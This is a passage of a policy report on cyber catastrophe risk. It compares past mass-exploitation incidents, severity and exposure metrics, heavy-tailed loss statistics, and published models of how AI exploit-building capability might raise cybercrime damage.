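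These are extreme events, but ordinary breaches also often start without a software flaw. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers the year to October 2024, found that about 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up by a third from a year earlier, and 22% began with stolen login details. The 20% figure excludes breaches that employees caused by mistake or through misuse. The vulnerability share has probably changed since, because AI came into wide use only after the period covered.

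If 20% of breaches begin with a vulnerability, a change in vulnerabilities alone has a limited effect on the total number of breaches. For example, if AI doubled the 20 such breaches in every 100 and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 120, and the share that begin with a vulnerability would rise to a third. However, this calculation counts every breach equally, and one flaw can affect many organisations in a single weekend, as it did with the 2,700 in the MOVEit attack.

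### The cases side by side

The first table gives the starting position of each attack that used a new flaw. The CVSS scores come from three versions of the scoring system, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Case | Severity score | Exposed systems | Patch when the main attacks began | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry (2017) | 8.1 | About 800,000 reachable from the internet, and more inside networks | Two months old | Reliable and public |
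| NotPetya (2017) | 8.1 | The same flaw, plus M.E.Doc's customers | Three months old | Reliable, with stolen passwords as well |
| Heartbleed (2014) | 5.0 | 24–55% of popular secure websites | Less than a day old | Reliable, but what it revealed was down to luck |
| Log4Shell (2021) | 10.0 | Hundreds of millions of devices, many out of reach | New, and incomplete at first | Simple and reliable |
| MOVEit (2023) | 9.8 | About 2,500 servers | None | Reliable and secret |
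| BlueKeep (2019) | 9.8 | About 950,000 | More than five months old | Often crashed the target |
| PHP2Shell (2026) | 9.2 | About 41 million services | None at first, then new | Mostly failed on normal servers |

The second table shows what happened next, with the two disasters that needed no new flaw:

| Case | Spread by itself | Aim | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Yes | Ransom | More than 200,000 computers; up to $4 billion |
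| NotPetya | Yes | Destruction | More than $10 billion |
| Heartbleed | No | Stealing data | A few known thefts, one possibly large |
| Log4Shell | No major worm | Spying, ransom and mining cryptocurrency | Less than experts feared; no reliable total |
| MOVEit | No | Stealing files for ransom | More than 2,700 organisations and 95 million people |
| BlueKeep | No, though a worm was possible | Mining cryptocurrency | Minor |
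| PHP2Shell | No | Partly to recruit machines for botnets | No confirmed break-in at a real organisation by 26 October; precautionary shutdowns |
| Change Healthcare | Not through a new flaw | Ransom | 190 million people; about $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike | No, but the supplier sent it to all customers | None; an accident | 8.5 million machines; $5.4 billion at the largest US companies |

### Which measure would have worked on the day

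Severity scores are a poor warning of mass attacks. A threshold of 9.0 would have flagged Log4Shell, MOVEit, BlueKeep and PHP2Shell, but missed the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya, which did the most damage of the six. Lowering the threshold to 7.0 would catch that flaw, but would also flag around half of all scored flaws.

The number of systems exposed to the internet is an even worse predictor of harm by itself. MOVEit had by far the fewest exposed systems and was one of the most harmful cases, while PHP2Shell had about 16,000 times as many and caused little known harm. The number would have been more useful when combined with information about what the systems held. On the day of disclosure, anyone could have known that a file-transfer server was likely to hold sensitive files, although few people could have guessed how many organisations shared each server.

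The deadlines in CISA's 2026 directive do better. On exposed machines, the flaws behind WannaCry, Log4Shell, MOVEit and BlueKeep would all have had a three-day deadline from the start, because an attacker could automate a complete takeover. PHP2Shell would have had the same deadline unless the assessor decided that nobody could yet automate the attack reliably. Heartbleed gives only partial control, so it would have had a 14-day deadline, shortened to three days once CISA listed it.

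The rule works well as a guide to patching because it catches the worst flaws and a false alarm causes only some hurried work. Patching within three days would have stopped most of WannaCry, but it would not have helped the MOVEit victims whose files Cl0p took before a patch existed. The rule is much weaker as a forecast of harm, since it puts BlueKeep and EternalBlue in the same group.

The clearest difference between the cases is whether attackers had an exploit that worked reliably on ordinary systems. They had one for the EternalBlue flaw, Heartbleed, Log4Shell and MOVEit, but not for BlueKeep or, in its first week, PHP2Shell. Defenders could not always have known this on the day a flaw was disclosed. Attacks using the MOVEit and Log4Shell flaws were already under way by then, and attacks using Heartbleed started within a day. But when Microsoft patched the EternalBlue flaw, the public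 did not know that an exploit existed. It learned this a month later, which still left four weeks to patch before WannaCry.

Even this measure only separates the flaws that attackers used widely from those they did not. It can't explain why NotPetya did much more damage than Log4Shell. That difference had more to do with what the attackers wanted and how far they could get inside each victim's network.

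Six flaws are also too few to prove a rule. Suppose that we compare six cases, four harmful and two not, on seven yes-or-no facts that are really just coin tosses. Each fact has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, so the chance that at least one of the seven does is:

1 − (31/32)⁷ ≈ 20%

The finding about reliable exploits is more believable than a coincidence of this kind because the worm calculation shows a clear reason for it. The finding also fits the closely matched pair of Windows flaws.

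If reliable exploits make the difference, the time it takes to build one matters a great deal. Researchers privately had working BlueKeep exploits within weeks, but none became public for nearly four months. With PHP2Shell, two security companies overcame the main obstacle within about five days of the patch, and Mythos Preview had already built exploits from Firefox patches within hours. Defenders might therefore have much less time to respond to a flaw like BlueKeep today. PHP2Shell is also some evidence that attackers may not build reliable exploits that quickly, since attackers with access to capable AI models spent the first week after the patch sending millions of requests that mostly failed.

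## Which measures say something about catastrophe

Forecasts of ordinary attacks, such as EPSS scores, are easy to check because enough attacks happen within weeks to test the forecasts. Catastrophes may happen only once every few years, each with a different cause, so a measure could be wrong about them for decades before anyone noticed.

A good record on ordinary attacks is also weak evidence that a forecast will catch a catastrophic one. Suppose attackers use 1,000 flaws next year, and one causes more damage than the other 999 combined. A forecast that flags all of them except that one has 99.9% coverage but misses most of the damage.

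### Heavy-tailed losses

The example is extreme, but cyber losses do behave somewhat like this. They are heavy-tailed, which means that a few very large losses make up much of the total. Heights are the opposite, since the tallest person in a city adds almost nothing to the average. Researchers often describe a heavy tail with a power law:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss the rule covers, and the tail exponent a determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1.5, losses ten times as large are about 32 times as rare. If a is 0.74, they are only 5.5 times as rare, so the larger losses add up to more even though there are fewer of them.

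When a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. Real losses can't exceed the world's total wealth, but the average of past losses is still a poor guide to future ones, because the next big event may exceed all the earlier ones combined.

Published estimates of the tail exponent for cyber losses are mostly below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies that put it between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found values below 1 for losses from 2008 to 2020, regardless of business sector. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found the same for the number of identities stolen per incident. It points out that with such a heavy tail, total losses grow faster than the number of incidents, because more incidents mean more chances of an enormous one. Losses that rise faster than incidents are therefore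 not proof that attackers have improved.

Catastrophes usually hit many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents with several victims and found more than 150, including MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike. They lacked reliable figures for total losses, so they measured each incident by its number of victims. A power law with a tail exponent of about 0.74 fitted plausibly. They then extended it to events larger than any in the data, assuming that losses rise in line with victims and that MOVEit cost $2 billion:

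| Size relative to MOVEit | Implied loss | Average estimate of the years between such events |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $2 billion | 4 |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 |

The lower rows are very uncertain. The 206 years is an average over 10,000 refits of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years, so a few refits with extremely long gaps pull it up. The best-fitting exponent alone gives a shorter gap:

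4.2 × 5.5 × 5.5 ≈ 127 years

Two curves with thinner tails also fitted the data very slightly better than the power law, and under either one the largest events would be much rarer.

Past losses suggest that the fit instead predicts too few very costly events. A separate list of past catastrophes puts the cost of MOVEit at $1 billion and includes nine events between 1998 and 2026 that were at least ten times as costly. The fit predicts only one in those 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on that list date from 1998 to 2004, and that victims and losses don't match exactly. That is a fair defence, but it also means that their dollar estimates are much weaker than their estimates of victim numbers. NotPetya did its damage by destroying data, which a count of victims would not capture.

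Insurers also estimate extreme losses by imagining a particular disaster. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, modelled an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business worldwide. Across three versions of the scenario, the loss over five years ranges from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. Lloyd's puts the probabilities of the three versions at 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, or 3.94% together, so the expected loss is about $140 billion.

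The period those probabilities cover is unclear. Lloyd's describes them as chances over the next five years, but also labels the 3.32% version a 1-in-30-year event. An event that happens once in 30 years on average has about a 16% chance of happening within five years. If 3.32% is the yearly chance, the expected loss over five years is nearly five times the published figure.

Lloyd's expects a disaster of this size much more often than Henderson and colleagues do, whether its total chance of 3.94% is yearly (about once in 25 years) or covers five years (about once in 125 years). Their fit gives about once in 900 years for a loss of $2 trillion. The two methods also measure losses differently, so some disagreement is natural. But *Counting the economic cost*, the Lloyd's report, acknowledges that there are few precedents, and that payments companies share little software, so the attack would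 have to be extremely sophisticated. Its probabilities are weak evidence about how likely the attack is, though the scenario is useful for asking whether insurers could survive such a loss.

### When more flaws mean a worse disaster

Under some conditions, a count of flaws does tell us about the worst case. Suppose that attackers weaponize n flaws, and that each causes one loss drawn independently from the same power law. The expected number of losses above x is n × (m ÷ x)^a. The largest loss will typically be around the size at which that number is one:

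n × (m ÷ x)^a = 1, so x = m × n^(1/a)

If a is 1.5 and n doubles, the typical largest loss grows by about 59%:

2^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.59

The effect is stronger with a heavier tail:

| Tail exponent | Largest loss with twice as many flaws | With ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.74 | 2.6 times | 22 times |
| 0.65 | 2.9 times | 35 times |

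People who worry about catastrophe may care more about the chance of a loss above some fixed amount, such as $10 billion. As long as that chance is small, it roughly doubles when n doubles, whatever the exponent. If one weaponized flaw in 1,000 leads to such a loss, 20 weaponized flaws give a 2.0% chance of at least one such loss, and 40 give a 3.9% chance.

So if AI doubled the number of weaponized flaws and changed nothing else, we should expect about twice the risk of a catastrophe.

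### When they don't

The n in this calculation counts weaponized flaws, and most flaws are never weaponized. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.4 attacked flaws per 100 records, 10,000 flaws would include about 140 attacked ones. If AI finds another 10,000 that nobody weaponizes, the total doubles but n stays at 140. Something similar may have happened at the Glasswing firms, which disclosed many more flaws without a clear rise in the number attacked. A model that builds exploits for known flaws could also raise n without finding any new ones.

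Many flaws can also do only limited harm. If 500 sites use a website plugin and an attack costs each site at most $20,000, one flaw in the plugin can cause at most $10 million of damage. A thousand more flaws like it would greatly increase the count and could do a lot of harm altogether, but none could cause a $10 billion disaster by itself, whereas one new flaw in a program that updates millions of machines could.

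Attackers choose which flaws to weaponize. An attacker with 20 flaws to pick from will usually find a more useful one than an attacker with ten. Extra flaws can therefore make the worst attack worse even if the number of attacks stays the same.

This applies only to flaws that attackers know about. When defenders find a flaw first and owners install the fix, attackers have one fewer to use. Ten thousand newly found flaws could therefore raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on who found them and how quickly owners install the fixes.

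### How little a clean record rules out

As far as anyone knows, none of the 1,061 AI-found flaws in VulnCheck's sample has led to a catastrophe. If each flaw independently had a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^1061. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.28%:

(1 − 0.0028)^1061 ≈ 0.05

A rate above 0.28% is therefore hard to reconcile with the record, but any lower rate is compatible with it. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 CVE records credited to AI from January to October 2026. At the highest rate that the sample allows, those flaws would cause about six catastrophes:

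2,290 × 0.0028 ≈ 6.4

Nobody thinks the true rate is that high, but the sample is far too small to rule it out. Lowering the limit to one flaw in 10,000 would require about 30,000 flaws without a catastrophe.

Suppose that ten of the 318,000 flaws that EPSS covers, or one in 31,800, have led to catastrophes. If AI-found flaws were ten times as likely as those flaws to lead to one, we would expect 0.33 catastrophes among 1,061 of them, and there would still be a 72% chance of seeing none.

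The quiet months since April 2026 are similarly weak evidence. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event the size of MOVEit happens about every 4.2 years, which gives an 85% chance of eight months without one. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would be 73%, so a quiet period should make us only slightly more confident that the rate hasn't doubled.

### Models that multiply

If the record of past attacks is too thin, researchers can instead estimate each part of the risk and combine the parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, found only a small number of publications that offer a method for this. The basic formula is simple:

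yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the yearly harm is $100 million. If AI raises each of the four inputs by half, the harm rises to about $506 million. Errors also multiply, so if each input could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

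In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated the risk without AI from past attacks and expert review. To estimate what AI adds, they had to convert scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, into changes in the formula's four inputs. No data show how many more ransomware attacks would succeed with help from an AI that scores 12.5% on BountyBench.

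Nine security experts made that judgement for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five different experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but their estimates of numbers and damage were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

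AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The two decreases were partly an artifact of the method, since the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

The method Murray and colleagues used also provides little information about catastrophe, because the experts estimated average harm and their uncertainty about that average, but did not separately estimate extreme events. The researchers acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and that decision-makers may want to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

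#### A $67.9 billion estimate

Another model starts from cybercrime worldwide. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) provides a baseline for the research organisation GovAI, whose *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose another $200 billion, and the remaining $100 billion is spent on extra defence.

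Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divided this $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much harm a model like Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more attempts with it, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts and $4 million of damage per success:

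50,000 × 10% × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's undefended test network. Anterola and colleagues chose the other three numbers themselves. If a security team cut the 60% to 12%, as in the earlier example, the $12 billion would fall to $2.4 billion.

All ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of that comes from phishing, simple malware and other attacks that need little skill. Attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole countries add only about $10 million, because Anterola and colleagues assumed that almost none of the extra attempts would succeed. They also capped the damage at $3 billion for an attack on infrastructure and $10 billion for an attack on a whole country, far below the damage in the Lloyd's scenario.

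The estimate therefore mostly reflects a large increase in ordinary crime. Anyone who thought AI added a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack would have to add $10 billion to the estimate, and the formula can't be used to judge whether 1% is reasonable.

| Input | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attempts | Past data and expert review; AI's effect is a judgement | Chosen to fit the $500 billion total; AI's effect is a judgement |
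| Chance of success | Test scores are measured; their effect on real attacks is a judgement | Measured on a test network for two kinds of attack; assumed for the other eight |
| Damage per success | Past data and expert review; AI's effect is a judgement | Assumed, and unchanged by AI |
| Better defence with AI | Left out | Left out of the main estimate |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge all this and make a strong claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year even if the world's cybercrime costs just $100 billion. They also show that the total would be about $30.7 billion if AI helped defenders prevent three quarters of the added low-skill crime. These are yearly totals, so they don't imply that any single attack would cost $1 billion.

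#### Working backwards from a disaster

GovAI has also worked backward from particular disasters to what attackers would need. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in losses, an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is 700 million person-days, about 10,000 times the disruption from the largest cyberattack on a power grid so far. The report considers physically damaging critical equipment and prolonging a cascading blackout, and finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either possible. The main limit seems to be the attackers' capacity to run such a large operation.

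*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) does the same for worms that damage data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. These worms spread by themselves, so an attacker doesn't need a large team at every target. Discovery and exploit tests are therefore probably more relevant to worms than to attacks on the grid, where an attacker could have working exploits but lack the people to use them.

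This approach is less tidy than one formula for all cybercrime, and it can miss disasters that nobody thought to describe. But it is better suited to assessing catastrophe because it involves working out what would stop a particular attack from growing.

### What might hold attackers back

Even a capable attacker may not want a catastrophe. Criminals want money, and a government that shuts down another country's hospitals risks retaliation. Writing for the think tank CEPA, James Lewis argues that these limits matter more than Mythos does. Lewis thinks the leading cyber powers have probably had similar abilities for years, at greater cost, and that advanced criminals already succeed so often that AI mainly makes their work cheaper. Lewis expects crime to surge but thinks fear of escalation will keep restraining major powers outside wartime.

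If this is right, counting flaws is of little use for judging the risk of catastrophe, because a shortage of flaws isn't what has prevented one. But Lewis weakens this argument by claiming that the main beneficiaries will be less capable states and criminal groups. Restraint by a few major powers doesn't protect anyone from a larger group of newcomers. If each actor capable of a catastrophic attack had an independent 1% chance of attempting one in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 10% with ten such actors and 63% with 100.

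Restraint has also failed before, when NotPetya hit companies with no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. An attacker may lose control of an attack that was meant to be limited.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more worried about defenders. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that policymakers should act urgently because flaws may be found faster than they can be fixed. IAPS is particularly concerned about flaws that are easy to exploit and affect millions of systems, as Log4Shell did. It thinks that two or three times as many of these would overwhelm the people who install patches. In a survey it cites, only 15% of organisations with industrial control systems patched them at least monthly.

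Counting only the flaws that could plausibly cause a disaster is much more useful than counting all flaws. But Log4Shell did less known harm than experts feared, so even this narrower count could overstate the danger.

Some of IAPS's evidence for urgency is also weak. It cites a fall in the average time from disclosure to exploitation, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the records they studied. If the average groups flaws by year of disclosure, it will always look short for the newest ones, because slower attacks on them haven't happened yet. IAPS was closer to right about Chinese models. It expected them to match Mythos Preview by November 2026, and GLM-5.3 came close at building exploits in August.

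In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin puts the chance that people have overstated Mythos' abilities at about even, and withdraws an earlier description of the model as able to break into almost any computer on Earth. But Wiblin objects that the tests on which Mythos looked unremarkable don't measure the ability that worried people most, finding serious unknown flaws in important software. A model could gain that ability while its scores on other tests rose steadily.

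That objection was a good one in the spring, but OpenAI's expert-led tests of GPT-6 Astra have since measured this ability. The tests still don't show what attackers would do with it.

Wiblin also thinks the absence of visible disasters is weak evidence, since safeguards may be working, break-ins may be secret or attackers may be slow to change. Lewis agrees that break-ins may be secret, and expects states to use new flaws first to plant malicious code for later use. Safeguards are becoming a less convincing explanation now that anyone can run GLM-5.3 without them. If attacks stay rare well into 2027, Lewis's account of motives will look stronger, although planted code could go unnoticed until a war.

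IAPS, Lewis and Wiblin disagree mainly about what is scarce. IAPS thinks it is the capacity to repair systems, while Lewis thinks it is the will to attack. Wiblin is less specific, but holds that a large gain in ability is reason enough to prepare. The power-grid study suggests that the scarce resource may instead be trained people who can run a large operation. If so, tests of whole attacks would be more informative than counts of flaws.

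### How each measure performs

None of the measures has a record of predicting catastrophes, because there have been too few to test one against. Some have predicted other things fairly well. People can also distort every one of them, deliberately or not:

| Measure | What it has been shown to predict | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Count of flaws found | Maintainers' workload | Search for longer, scan neglected code, or count duplicates and unchecked reports |
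| CVSS score | Experts' opinion of severity; only slightly better than chance at picking attacked flaws | Assume the worst case, or choose the version that gives the preferred score |
| Exploit tests | Nothing yet outside the laboratory; they show what a model can do with known flaws | Switch off defences, allow more time, or train on published exploits |
| Tests of whole attacks | Nothing yet on real networks; success on an easy range did not predict success on a harder one | Use a weak network, or count one success in many tries as a pass |
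| EPSS | Attempted attacks in the next 30 days | Publish fake exploit code or stir up discussion of a flaw |
| Catalogues of exploited flaws | Which flaws need fixing soon, but not how much harm they will do | Hide attacks, or add sources so that the total rises |
| Exposed systems | How many machines an attack could reach at most; a poor guide to harm by itself | Hide version numbers, or count every installed copy as reachable |
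| Reliable exploit for ordinary systems | Wide use by attackers, in six past cases | Demonstrate it on an unusual configuration, or claim success without publishing the method |
| Models of yearly harm | Nothing yet; nobody has checked one against later losses | Choose the guessed inputs to reach the preferred total |
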